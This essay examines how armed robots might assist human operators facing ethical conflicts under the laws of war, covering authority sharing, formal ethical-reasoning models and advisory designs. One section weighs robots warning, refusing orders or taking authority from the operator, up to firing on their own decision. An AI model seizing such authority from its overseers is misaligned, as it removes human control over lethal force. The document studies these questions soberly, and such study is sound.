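# Robot assistance to a human operator during ethical conflicts in armed operations

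## What an ethical conflict is for the operator of an armed robot

An armed robot is an uncrewed vehicle, such as a drone or a tracked ground vehicle, that carries weapons and can perceive, plan and act partly by itself. A human operator directs it and can order it to use force. The operator must follow the laws of war and the orders of his or her own force, often with very little time to decide, and the rules that apply to a decision sometimes conflict. Since the late 2000s, roboticists, philosophers and lawyers have discussed whether the robot could help in such cases by supplying facts, recommending a course of action, declining to fire, or even taking the decision away from the operator.

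That proposal includes two different jobs: helping an operator who faces a real conflict between rules, and stopping an operator who is about to break a clear rule. A robot needs a rule and a good camera to stop someone from shooting a man with his hands up. But in a real conflict, the operator has no rule that settles what to do.

### How the operator and the robot share the work

*Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots* (Gros, Tessier and Pichevin, 2012) describes the autonomy of present robots as an autonomy of means and not of ends. The operator sets the goals, along with some methods or partial plans for reaching them, and the robot works out the rest. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015) treats the human and the machine as a team with a common goal, in which some functions can be carried out only by the human and others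 only by the machine. The division of work may change between phases of a mission and may differ between functions. For example, a drone may fly itself and keep its camera on a vehicle while only a human controls its weapon.

Authority is the power, at a given moment, to decide what the robot does. According to Boissier and colleagues, one party has authority over a resource, a task or a goal if it can control it at the other's expense. Authority sharing allows authority to pass between operator and robot during a mission. Under cooperative sharing, each party waits until the other has finished. Under exclusionary sharing, only one party may interrupt the other. Under preemptive sharing, both may interrupt, and unless some rule limits the interruptions, control can pass back and forth repeatedly, a fault that Boissier and colleagues call authority oscillation. In an armed robot, this could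 mean an order to fire, a cancellation and a second order to fire within a few seconds.

Engineers also distinguish systems by who may change how much the robot does on its own. With adjustable autonomy, only the operator decides, at any time and without having to give reasons. With adaptive autonomy, only the robot decides, using criteria set by its designers, and the operator can take authority back only when the robot requests it. With mixed initiative, both can decide, so they have to share authority. Gros and colleagues prefer to study authority rather than autonomy, which is a property of the machine, because designers often neglect the operator's own failures and a study of authority has to examine both the operator and the robot.

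### The rules that bind the operator

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which 169 states had accepted by April 2010. The International Committee of the Red Cross published its official wording in *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010).

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection only while he is taking part. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one.

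The rule of proportionality bans an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, but no treaty specifies how much harm a given advantage can justify.

Precautions in attack are the steps that people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must take to spare civilians. They include checking the target, choosing the weapon and method, and giving effective advance warning, according to *Principle of precautions*, a page by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, traces the duty to both treaty and customary law.

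Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what the law forbids.

### Where rules end and ethics begins

Gros and colleagues use "morality" and "ethics" in narrow senses. Morality supplies principles of good and bad behaviour, such as "Killing is wrong". Ethics begins when legal or moral rules conflict, or when no rule guides the action. Their example is a soldier who has orders to hurt no civilian and to neutralise any armed person, and who meets an armed civilian. They accept that the phrase "ethical rules" makes no sense under these definitions.

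Other writers use the words "morality" and "ethics" differently. Boissier and colleagues point out that the two words, one from Latin and one from Greek, originally meant the same thing. They follow the philosopher André Comte-Sponville, who assigns unconditional commands to morality and relative judgements of good and bad to ethics. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2016), in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, start from Paul Ricoeur, for whom a norm states what is compulsory or prohibited, while ethics goes further and concerns what is fair, for oneself and for others. Gros and colleagues' usage best suits a question about machines, because it separates following a rule, which a programmer can at least try to write down, from deciding what to do when the rules give no answer.

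The armed civilian example presents a real conflict between orders only in some circumstances. The man's legal protection depends on what he is doing, and carrying a rifle is not enough to remove it. If he is minding his goats, he remains protected, and the law settles the matter: the soldier may not shoot him, whatever the second order seems to require. If he is firing at the soldier's unit, he temporarily loses his protection and the law permits the shot, but the order to hurt no civilian still stands, so the soldier has two orders that he cannot both obey. If the soldier cannot tell which of these the man is doing, his problem is a lack of knowledge.

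An ethical conflict is a situation in which the applicable rules or values clash, or no rule settles what to do. Bonnemains and colleagues define an ethical dilemma, which is harder to resolve, as a situation in which nobody can decide without overriding one of their own principles. The soldier might escape a dilemma by disarming the man without hurting him, so Gros and colleagues think that solving an ethical conflict takes some creativity to find an option the rules don't list.

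Waiting does not avoid the conflict either. Bonnemains and colleagues count "doing nothing" among the possible decisions. In one of their test cases, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody switches it to a track where it will kill one, and leaving the switch alone is a decision whose effect is five deaths. Their model also assumes that the person deciding knows every possible decision and all its effects, which few operators ever do.

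### The roadside, in four versions

An invented case helps distinguish four situations an operator may face. An armed drone circles above a country road. Its camera shows a man digging at the roadside with a child beside him. A friendly convoy is 90 seconds away, and a radio warning may or may not stop it in time. The operator has authority over the weapon.

In the bomb version, the operator sees the man lower an artillery shell into the hole and run a wire from it. The man is clearly planting a bomb and is a lawful target while he does so, but the child is not. If the operator fires, the child will probably die. If the operator holds fire and the warning fails, soldiers in the convoy may die. Proportionality requires comparing these losses, but there is no set scale for doing so, and two careful officers could reach opposite answers in good faith. Even if the strike is lawful, the operator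 still has to decide whether to fire, because the law permits the strike but does not require it. This is a clash of rules and values, and it also becomes a dilemma once the radio fails.

In the farmer version, the operator sees the same picture without the shell, and the man may be laying a bomb or clearing a ditch. Under the rule about doubt, the operator must treat him as a civilian, but doesn't know which he is doing. Ten seconds of video from a better angle might resolve the difficulty, whereas no amount of video would resolve it in the bomb version. The two versions do overlap, because Protocol I does not state how much doubt is enough. An operator who has to decide that with a convoy approaching is also deciding how much danger to the soldiers is acceptable to avoid killing a farmer.

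In the surrender version, the man has noticed the drone. He drops the shovel, steps into the open and stands still with his hands raised. The operator orders the drone to fire anyway. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids an attack on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, so long as he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. The ban also covers a person whom the attacker should have recognised as surrendering. DCAF, a Geneva centre that works on the governance of security forces, notes that the statute of the International Criminal Court makes killing a combatant who has surrendered a war crime. This is a clear violation, meaning an act that a settled legal rule forbids on the known facts. The operator may feel torn, perhaps because friends have died on that road, but no rule favours firing, and a soldier who received such an order would have a duty to disobey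 it. Real surrenders to an aircraft can be hard to recognise, but this version assumes that the gesture is unmistakable.

In the last situation, the drone sends its pictures and the operator doesn't respond. The link may have dropped, or the operator may have fainted or be looking at another screen. Gros and colleagues list tiredness, stress and attentional blindness (failing to notice what is in plain view) among the states that a robot might detect. There may be a bomb or a ditch on the road, so this situation occurs together with one of the others, which determines what is at stake. The weapon stays unused, but nobody has chosen that, and someone must be available to make a decision before the question of which decision is right can be addressed.

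### Where conflicts arise, and ways of managing them

ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), the French research project for which Boissier and colleagues wrote their roadmap, sorted ethical conflicts by where they arise. The word "agent" in its documents covers people as well as robots and software. Belloni, Berger and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, name four places, which can overlap:

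- within one agent, which has to deal with inconsistent ethical rules;
- between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to, as when individual and common welfare pull apart;
- between an agent and a human operator or user, who disagree about a decision that raises ethical issues;
- among several agents, humans included, whose goals conflict.

In the bomb version, the conflict starts within the operator. If the robot recommends holding fire and the operator wants to shoot, the conflict is also between the operator and the robot. If the convoy's commander radios to demand a strike, it involves several agents. If the operator morally objects to a strike that the rules of engagement allow, the conflict is between the operator and the system.

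The list is useful for finding conflicts, but it does not separate a clash of rules from a clear violation. Belloni and colleagues hold that there is no right way to manage any ethical conflict. Yet in one of their own cases, a drone's operator orders a disproportionate retaliation, and the right answer is clear enough. A robot and its operator may also disagree only about facts, not goals. Boissier and colleagues show the difference with two agents that control an aircraft's altitude. If both believe they are at 4,000 feet, and one wants to climb to 6,000 while the other wants to descend to 2,000, their goals conflict. If both want to be at 5,000 feet, but one believes they are at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, they will also steer in opposite directions, but a working altimeter would resolve the disagreement.

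Belloni and colleagues suggest several ways to manage a conflict. An agent can delay the decision, delegate it (openly or by default), give up a goal, or look for new data that might change its assessment. Where several agents are involved, one may take over from the others. How well each course works depends on the situation. New data is the obvious thing to look for in the farmer version, but in the bomb version it helps only if it shows, for example, that the child has walked away. Delay does little harm in the first half-minute but may lead to deaths in the last. Giving up the convoy's goal of arriving on time is probably the best course if somebody thinks of it early enough. Delegation by default is the most worrying, because an operator who is short of time may unintentionally hand the decision to the robot.

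### From information to takeover

A robot can intervene in an operator's decision more or less deeply. The five steps below run from the lightest intervention to the heaviest.

| Step | What the robot does | At the roadside |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Supplies facts that bear on the decision | Shows that the child is two metres from the man and the convoy 70 seconds away |
| Advise | Sets out options or recommends one | Recommends a call to the convoy before any strike |
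| Warn | Points to a harm or a breach that the intended act would bring | Signals that the man has raised his hands |
| Refuse | Does not carry out an order, while the operator keeps authority over everything else | Does not fire at the surrendered man, but still flies where the operator sends it |
| Take over | Takes authority from the operator and acts on its own decision | Alerts the convoy when the operator is silent or, at the extreme, fires |

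Gros and colleagues combine several of these steps. They propose that the robot display relevant information and act as an "ethical handrail" that keeps the operator's choice within the laws of war.

When a robot informs, advises or warns, the operator keeps all authority, though a confident recommendation with 70 seconds to go may decide the matter in practice. A refusal shifts authority over a single act to the robot, and a human can take it back with an override, a decision that sets aside the robot's refusal or stops its action. Refusing is the cautious choice in the surrender version, but in the bomb version a drone that will not fire has in effect put the child's life before the soldiers' lives, on a question the law left to a person's judgement. Takeover covers the widest range of actions. Gros and colleagues give the example of a robot that returns to base because its operator has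 neglected the fuel. Few people would object to that, but the same transfer of authority could also end with the robot deciding to kill someone.

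## Which parts of a moral judgement a machine can carry out

A strike decision involves at least five steps: perceiving the facts, noticing that they raise a conflict, applying the rules, weighing what the rules leave open, and deciding. In the bomb version of the roadside case, the operator sees the shell and the child, realises that a strike would set the child's life against the soldiers' lives, checks that the man is a lawful target, compares the expected losses, and then fires or holds fire. An experienced officer may do most of this at a glance, but it helps to separate the steps because a machine can do some of them far better than others.

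### From seeing to deciding

Machines already do much of the perceiving. Image-recognition software can find a man in a drone's video, follow him and measure how far he is from a child. But "civilian" is a legal status, which a camera cannot detect. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, argues that robots respond only to physical features, so a programmer has to replace each moral property with a physical stand-in. The ban on killing innocent people might become a ban on firing at bipeds that carry no weapon or wear no uniform of a certain kind. This works fairly well when both armies wear uniforms, but badly against terrorists and spies, who hide what they are. There may be too few of them for machine learning to find a pattern, and they can change their clothes once they know what the software detects.

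A shell and a wire at the roadside are good evidence, but a shovel is not. The man may regain his protection an hour later on his way home, though he will look the same.

Noticing an ethical conflict may be harder to automate than it seems. *Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) presents a formal model for judging decisions in a dilemma, but it assumes that somebody has already recognised the dilemma. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, sketches two arrangements for recognising one. In the first, a human watches what a drone sees and takes over when a moral question comes up. In the second, the machine uses just enough moral reasoning to recognise such a question and then leaves it to the human.

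A crude alarm, such as one that sounds whenever an unidentified person is inside the blast radius, might be enough for the second arrangement. It would sound often, and operators may not tolerate that. The TNO team had eight soldiers walk on a treadmill through a virtual mission with unarmed robots, and several said that human control mattered but should not mean approving many of the robot's activities. An alarm that fails to sound is worse than one that sounds too often, because the operator may never learn that there was a decision to make.

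Applying a clear rule is the step best suited to programming. Ronald Arkin designed his ethical governor, a component that checks a proposed lethal action against coded constraints, largely for this purpose. Programmers can even rank some conflicting rules in advance. In an example from Bonnemains and colleagues, a car on a motorway must do at least 80 km/h, but on black ice it must do no more than 30 km/h. A program that puts the ice rule first will handle this correctly. However, Gros and colleagues argue that no set of rules covers every situation, mostly because the rules leave out the context of the particular mission.

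Miller also objects that the rules of war depend on one another. Distinction forbids putting civilians at unnecessary risk as well as aiming at them, so applying it also requires asking what is militarily necessary. Events elsewhere in the war can matter too. If the convoy is carrying ammunition to a besieged garrison, the strike brings a larger military advantage than if the trucks are empty, even though the road and the man will look the same.

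When rules don't settle a decision, someone has to weigh the options. Van Diggelen and colleagues retell a case from a US colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and there may be families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach or enter it and aim at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option divides the danger differently between soldiers and civilians, and withdrawing leaves the place to the enemy. Software could help by estimating how many people are inside, but it would have no common unit for comparing the danger to a family with the value of taking the rooftop.

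A machine can easily decide if deciding only means setting off a weapon, but it is harder to tell whether the machine has made a decision or carried out someone else's. Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO give a series of naval examples. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. An intelligent mine explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship. An uncrewed vessel attacks whatever its software classifies as a threat. The machine's freedom to interpret its orders grows with each example, and the researchers accept that there is no sharp boundary between carrying out a decision and making one.

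### Positions on dividing the work

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held a round table with independent experts in August 2017 on whether people may leave life-and-death decisions to machines. ICRC (2018) ranks human agency first among the ethical considerations that emerged, whether the weapon is simple or sophisticated.

Van Diggelen and colleagues turn a similar concern into a design requirement. They define meaningful human control as humans being able to make all the moral decisions, with machines making none. To be able to make these decisions, the human needs enough time, information and awareness of the situation, so a system that wakes an operator three seconds before impact does not meet the requirement. Their main premise is that machines cannot appreciate the emotional impact of a decision. They define a moral decision very broadly, as any decision that affects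 human values, including a decision to do nothing or to pass the matter to someone else.

Requiring the human to make every such decision on the spot would be unworkable. Armed forces want autonomous machines partly because radio links fail, events move too fast, or there are too many robots for the available operators. The TNO team therefore distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise as it arises. A commander could decide before take-off that the drone will never fire when a child is within 50 metres. During the mission, the drone only has to recognise a child and measure a distance. The commander has had time to think, but did not know that a convoy would be 90 seconds away. The team therefore recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping realtime control for late changes.

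People can also exercise prior control by choosing where the machine may act alone. The naval gun Goalkeeper can fire without a human order, but crews use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and debris does less harm. Little moral judgement is needed there, unlike on a country road with farmers on it.

Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson would give the machine a larger role in moral judgement. Their view appears in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply by eight researchers to critics of machine ethics. They argue that because engineers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, those machines need some ethics. For them, an ethical machine can make ethical decisions and act on them, but it isn't a full moral agent because it lacks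 the qualities that let us hold a person responsible. They count this as an advantage, but would keep humans in the loop where people do not agree on the ethics.

The Andersons' condition separates the surrender version of the roadside case from the bomb version. Hardly anyone defends shooting a man with his hands up, but careful officers disagree about the child and the convoy. The condition is less helpful when people disagree about whether a question is settled. For example, an army and the villagers it fights among may each think their own view of acceptable civilian losses is the settled one.

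Other contributors to the same reply take different views from the Andersons. Alan Winfield, a roboticist, wants to build moral machines to study moral behaviour, but is sceptical about using them in the real world. Fabio Fossa, a philosopher, points out that whether a machine is given a moral role depends on the task people automate. This is a problem for van Diggelen and colleagues, because an armed force that automates "keep this road clear of bombs" has already handed over some moral decisions, whatever its policy on human control.

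Gros and colleagues do not count rule-following as ethical reasoning, and they examine how sharing authority between the robot and the operator could help with ethical conflicts. Bonnemains and colleagues originally developed their model for a manager that would share authority between robot and human, taking into account the different arguments that arise from each one's point of view.

Miller argues that a robot cannot take part in a joint moral action because it cannot act for moral reasons. When two people lift a piano onto a truck, each wants it on the truck and each does his part because the other does his. A robot could take one end, adjust its grip and get the piano onto the truck, but it would be carrying out a programmed function. Miller calls this a "joint doing". An operator and a drone may likewise bring about a strike together, but only the operator can have a moral reason for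 it. Miller limits his claim to existing and near-future robots.

The robot's lack of concern for people matters less for assistance than Miller suggests. If a drone holds fire on a man with raised hands, he survives even though the drone has no concern for him. The result depends on whether raised hands are a reliable sign of surrender and whether the software recognises them, and tests can answer both questions. Miller's point about motives is stronger in the bomb version, where the operator has to take a side on a question without an agreed answer and be able to give moral reasons for that choice afterwards.

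### A formal model of the weighing

The model of Bonnemains and colleagues shows what weighing looks like when somebody writes it out for a computer. They begin with facts, each of which has two opposite values, such as "five people are alive" and "five people are dead". A list of facts makes up a state of the world. A decision is a choice to do something or to do nothing. Two functions connect these parts:

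- Event(decision) gives the event that follows from a decision.
- Consequence(event, state) gives the new state of the world after that event.

In one example, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a fat man off a bridge into its path. The starting state is [man alive, five alive]. Pushing him leads to the event "trolley hits man" and the state [man dead, five alive]. Doing nothing leads to "trolley hits five" and [man alive, five dead].

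Three ethical theories then rate every decision as acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined.

The utilitarian model compares decisions only by their outcomes. It sorts the facts in each outcome into positive and negative ones. Decision A is acceptable and decision B unacceptable if A's positive facts are preferable to B's and A's negative facts are also preferable to B's. If either comparison fails, the acceptability of both decisions is undetermined. Some facts, such as a number of lives and the price of a factory, have no common measure, so the programmer can group facts into fields and rank the fields. If the human field ranks above the field of goods, any fact in the human field outranks any fact in the field of goods, regardless of the size of either.

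The deontological model evaluates only the decision itself, which the programmer labels good, neutral or bad. A decision is acceptable unless it is labelled bad.

The third model follows the doctrine of double effect, a principle that allows some harm as a side effect of a good act but never as the means to it. A decision has to pass three tests:

- The decision is good or neutral in itself.
- No negative fact is a means to a positive one.
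- The negative facts are proportional to the positive ones, meaning that their importance is lower or about the same.

In the footbridge dilemma, pushing the man is acceptable under the utilitarian model but not under the deontological model. Under the double-effect model, neither pushing him nor doing nothing is acceptable, because pushing him is bad in itself and uses his death as a means, while doing nothing lets five people die to spare one.

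The test of proportion needs one more rule, because a decision may have several good and several bad results. Bonnemains and colleagues propose two candidates. Under the first, each harm must be proportional to at least one good. Under the second, each good must have at least one harm proportional to it. In their 2016 example, Sam steals some candy. He thinks the guilt is proportional to the candy but the punishment is not. The theft fails the first rule because the punishment is not proportional to any good. It passes the second because the guilt is proportional to the candy, whatever the punishment.

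### The drone dilemma

Bonnemains and colleagues tested the three models on an invented case. An automated launcher is set to fire at a strategically important ammunition factory, and an allied drone has orders to destroy the launcher. Before the drone can act, a missile heads for a supply shed near civilians. The drone can put itself in the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat, or it can destroy the launcher, in which case the missile will harm the civilians.

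Four facts describe the case: whether the civilians are safe, whether the drone is undamaged, whether the goal is reached and whether the factory is safe. If the drone blocks the missile, the fact about the civilians is positive and the other three are negative. If it pursues the goal instead, all four values are reversed.

| Model | Block the missile | Pursue the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, no ranking of fields | Undetermined | Undetermined |
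| Utilitarian, humans ranked above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological, both decisions labelled good | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Acceptable under "match every harm", unacceptable under "match every good" |

The double-effect model produces the strangest result. It rules out the decision that saves the civilians, because losing the drone is both a harm and the means of saving them. Bonnemains and colleagues recognise the problem and ask whether we should not expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life.

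The inputs also conflict. For the utilitarian model, the researchers rank any fact about humans above any fact about goods. For the double-effect model, they assume that harm to the civilians is proportional to the safety of the factory. Someone who accepted the ranking would have good reason to question the assumption. Some of the disagreement in the table may therefore come from the researchers' inputs rather than the theories.

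"Match every good" has a serious defect for targeting, since extra damage can make a failing decision pass. Pursuing the goal fails this rule because harm to civilians is out of proportion to keeping a drone intact. If the same decision also breaks a window, every good has a harm proportional to it, because a broken window is trivial beside the drone, the mission or the factory. The decision then passes. Requiring both rules would not help, because the decision passes "match every harm" with or without the broken window.

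### The three models at the roadside

Bonnemains and colleagues' definitions also apply to the bomb version. The model requires certain facts, so this example assumes that the radio has failed and that four soldiers in the lead truck will die unless the operator fires. If the operator fires, the soldiers will live but the child will die. The example leaves out the man's own death for now.

| Model | What a person has to supply | Fire | Hold fire |
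|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | All lives count equally | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontological | A label for the strike | Acceptable if the label is "attack on a lawful target" (neutral), unacceptable if it is "killing" (bad) | Acceptable |
| Double effect | The same label, and a judgement of proportion | Acceptable if the strike is neutral and the child's death is proportional to four lives saved | Unacceptable, if four deaths are out of proportion to one life saved |

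The answers change with small changes to the case or to how the programmer enters the facts. With one soldier in the truck, the utilitarian model counts one life on each side and returns "undetermined" for both decisions. With two soldiers, and with the man's death now counted, two people die either way. If the programmer enters "two people at the roadside" as a single fact, the sides are equal and the result is again undetermined. If the programmer enters the man and the child as separate facts, the model compares the two soldiers with each of them in turn, ranks two lives above one both times, and accepts the strike, even though the losses are the same.

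Counting the man's death as a harm also makes firing unacceptable under the double-effect model, because killing him is the means by which the strike saves the convoy. By the same logic, the model would reject every deliberate attack on an enemy fighter, though the laws of war allow such attacks. A programmer who wants the model to match the law has to leave the man's death off the list of harms, and so makes a serious moral decision while filling in a list of facts.

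The model can also mislead an operator about the law. Holding fire is unacceptable under two of the three theories in the table, although the law does not require the strike. In the legal test of proportionality, the four soldiers' lives are only part of the expected military advantage, so the test does not compare lives with lives.

Bonnemains and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on the designer. People choose and calibrate the sensors, pick the facts that count, label decisions as good or bad, and rank the outcomes. The researchers do not explain where the rankings should come from. They conclude that one ethical theory is not enough and that a machine should consider several. For shared authority, they suggest only that the machine could show the operator possible decisions with arguments for and against each, including arguments from theories the operator might not have considered.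 Used this way, the disagreement in the table helps the operator see which value judgement the answer depends on.

One way to obtain the rankings is to copy them from particular people. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme called In the Moment in 2022 to explore this for battlefield triage, where trusted experts may disagree about whom to treat first. It aims to identify the attributes that guide such people's decisions and to build algorithms that share them. Somebody would still have to choose whom to copy. Triage is also easier in one respect, because a medic compares injured people with one another, while an operator may have to weigh harm to a child against a military advantage.

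### The computability argument

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that no computer can make certain moral choices, even when all the information is available and one option is clearly right.

In one story, an engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway signal box and hands over the complete source code. A robot has to read the code and decide whether to keep her in custody. She must stay if the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and go free if it never would.

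The proof relies on the halting problem, which Alan Turing analysed in 1936. No program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. If such a checker existed, somebody could use it to write a contrary program. This program would take the text of any program and run the checker to determine whether that program would stop when given its own text. It would then do the opposite, running forever if the answer was yes and stopping if the answer was no. When given its own text, the contrary program would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

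Englert and colleagues then relate judging the engineer to the halting problem. For any program B and input y, the engineer's signal-box software receives a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps, and misdirects the train only if B has stopped by then. The software always finishes quickly, but some signal makes it misdirect the train if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that could always judge the engineer correctly could therefore solve the halting problem.

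In a military version of the problem, terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles, and drones land on suspicious vehicles to inspect the code. A drone must use deadly force if, and only if, the code is malicious. No drone can judge this correctly for every possible program.

The theorem shows that no robot can make the right choice in every conceivable case, but it shows far less about a specific case, such as a drone above a country road. Every inspection program will misjudge some pieces of code or never finish judging them, but Englert and colleagues concede that these pieces may be rare and contrived. The proof also requires signals of unlimited length. If the signals have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a computer could in principle try each one, although this might take far too long to be useful.

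The argument also does not show that a human would do better. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about people, and a human inspector with the same source code might also fail. The moral question in their examples is easy, since the engineer should be released if her software is safe. The hard part is finding out what the software will do, which belongs to the step of perceiving the facts. The proof therefore has no bearing on whether a machine could weigh the child against the convoy.

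A robot that assists an operator can also report that it cannot tell and leave the decision to the human, although this counts as a failure under the theorem. Englert and colleagues favour a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but they also propose that the manufacturer of any autonomous machine should have to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. This avoids the halting problem, because a computer can check a finished proof line by line even though no program can find one for every piece of software. The proof would not show that the specification was morally right.

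## Giving advice: information, warnings, questions and recommendations

When an ethical conflict arises, Gros and colleagues would give the operator authority and have the robot display relevant information and act as an ethical handrail.

Somebody has to decide in advance what information is relevant enough to display. In the country road scenario, the camera, map and radio supply far more than an operator can take in during 90 seconds. Even if every figure is correct, a screen that puts the convoy's distance first nudges the operator towards firing, while one that puts the child's position first nudges them against it.

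The handrail needs coded rules and a prediction of the effects of the operator's act. This is feasible for a clear rule but harder for proportionality, which has no set scale. A robot might recognize a grossly disproportionate attack, such as dropping a large bomb on a crowded market to kill one sentry. But in the bomb version of the roadside case, a programmer would have had to decide in advance how to weigh the child against the soldiers, and an operator bound by that decision would have only nominal authority. The handrail is therefore most useful where there is no real conflict. Gros and colleagues leave open whether it would warn the operator or block the act.

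The researchers planned to test their ideas in two simulated battlefield scenarios, in which people throw rocks or plant explosives. They meant to lead the operator into immoral behaviour and see whether the robot responded correctly. This would test how the robot deals with misconduct, but it would reveal little about whether a display helps an operator who is honestly torn about what to do.

### Advice before the mission

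A machine can also give advice hours before anyone sees a man with a shovel. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a responsibility advisor, a program that tells operators what they are answerable for and records that they accept it. It works with two kinds of coded rule. Forbidding constraints rule out certain attacks and come mostly from the laws of war. Obligating constraints come from the rules of engagement for the particular mission and state when the robot must use force. Under this design the robot may fire only if a constraint obliges it to, so the operator has to understand every one of those obligations before take-off. The design has four stages:

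1. The operator confirms having had the training, and when. The program checks whether any prohibition has changed since then.
2. The program shows each obligation to use force in plain language, with its justification. The operator can ask for more detail and ticks each obligation separately.
3. The program recalls similar earlier missions, along with expert ethicists' verdicts on them, and the operator confirms having read these.
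4. The operator gives final authorisation.

The explanations must cover why force is militarily necessary, how the robot will identify a combatant, and how it will keep its response proportional to the threat.

Arkin and colleagues built part of this into MissionLab, a program for planning robot missions. The user logs in with a name, a military ID number and a training date, chooses a mission that a commander has already screened, and clicks through the obligations and any new prohibitions. The user then accepts responsibility by typing a name on the last screen. The prototype shows case studies from the news instead of the ethicists' verdicts that the design called for. Each case study has a summary, the relevant laws and a relevance rating.

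To test the program, an experimenter played an inexperienced user on two missions. The first came from a 2006 news report about Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The program displayed an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing near cultural property. The second came from a video in which a helicopter crew shoots three insurgents laying a bomb, killing two, and is then instructed to kill the wounded third. For this mission, the program displayed the user's duties towards prisoners.

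The trial showed that the right texts appear on the screen. It had no real operators and no comparison group, so it could not show whether anyone reads the texts or behaves differently afterwards, and Arkin and colleagues left that question to further experiments. In both missions, a rule settles the matter, at least as the researchers read the law, so neither tested advice in a real ethical conflict. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the US Army Research Office gave the wider project $300,000 over three years, and Arkin did not know whether the Department of Defense would ever use the result.

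An operator who ticks the same boxes before every flight will probably stop reading them. A checklist completed in the morning also cannot account for a child who appears beside the target that afternoon.

### Four forms of advice

Advice during the mission can take at least four forms. The table shows each in the farmer version of the roadside case, where the man may be laying a bomb or clearing a ditch.

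| Form of advice | What the operator might read on the screen |
|---|---|
| Missing facts | No shell or wire visible so far. A view from the east side would take ten seconds. |
| Warning about a rule | The man's status is in doubt. The law requires you to treat him as a civilian. |
| Question | What has he done that a farmer would not do? |
| Recommended act | Hold fire, call the convoy and move to the east side. |

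This version works best when the operator is missing facts. But a tired operator may read "no shell visible" as "no shell", when the man may have lowered the shell into the hole before the drone arrived.

Arkin and colleagues propose a warning for an operator who controls the weapon directly. When the operator first pulls the trigger, the system shows any constraint that the shot would breach, and the weapon fires only on a second pull. The warning can also state that nothing in the mission obliges the operator to fire. This would help the operator above the road, because someone under pressure can easily mistake permission to fire for a duty to fire. A warning about doubt would help less when the operator is fairly sure, because the law sets no threshold for how much doubt is enough.

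When the robot asks a question, the operator has to give a reason for their choice, which may turn out to be weak. A recommendation is the quickest kind of advice to act on but the hardest to check. The robot could explain its recommendation, but the operator would then have more to read when time is short, such as when a convoy is approaching.

In the bomb version, a robot that recommended firing or holding fire would be taking a side between the child and the soldiers. It could still help by asking a question that leads the operator to notice an overlooked option, such as a warning shot into the empty field.

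### The human legal adviser

Armed forces already have people who give this kind of advice. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available, when necessary, to advise commanders at the appropriate level on applying the Geneva Conventions and the Protocol, and on how to instruct the troops in them. Because the duty concerns commanders, it does not require a lawyer for every drone operator, and it does not oblige commanders to follow the advice they receive.

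A lawyer can ask what the commander is trying to achieve, notice that nobody has mentioned a child, and suggest a different plan. The commander can argue back, and after some months will know how far to trust this lawyer. But the lawyer may be on another call when a convoy is 90 seconds away, whereas software can be available on every flight.

In the farmer version, the lawyer can probably help most by teaching operators, weeks earlier, what the rule about doubt requires. The robot could then remind them of that guidance on screen at the right moment. Software that delivers a lawyer's judgement in this way is much easier to build than a replacement for the lawyer.

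### An artificial moral advisor

Article 82 covers legal advice, but an ethical conflict can remain after that advice is given. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose software for moral choices in general. The user supplies moral criteria directly or by answering questions about sample cases. The software gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that best fits the criteria, or ranks several options. Their examples come from civilian life, such as which bin to use for an empty cup, or which restaurant to choose if you care about animals.

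The software is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who has complete knowledge of the non-moral facts, no personal stake, no passions and perfect consistency. Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everybody, whereas the software's verdict about what a user ought to do is conditional on that user's principles.

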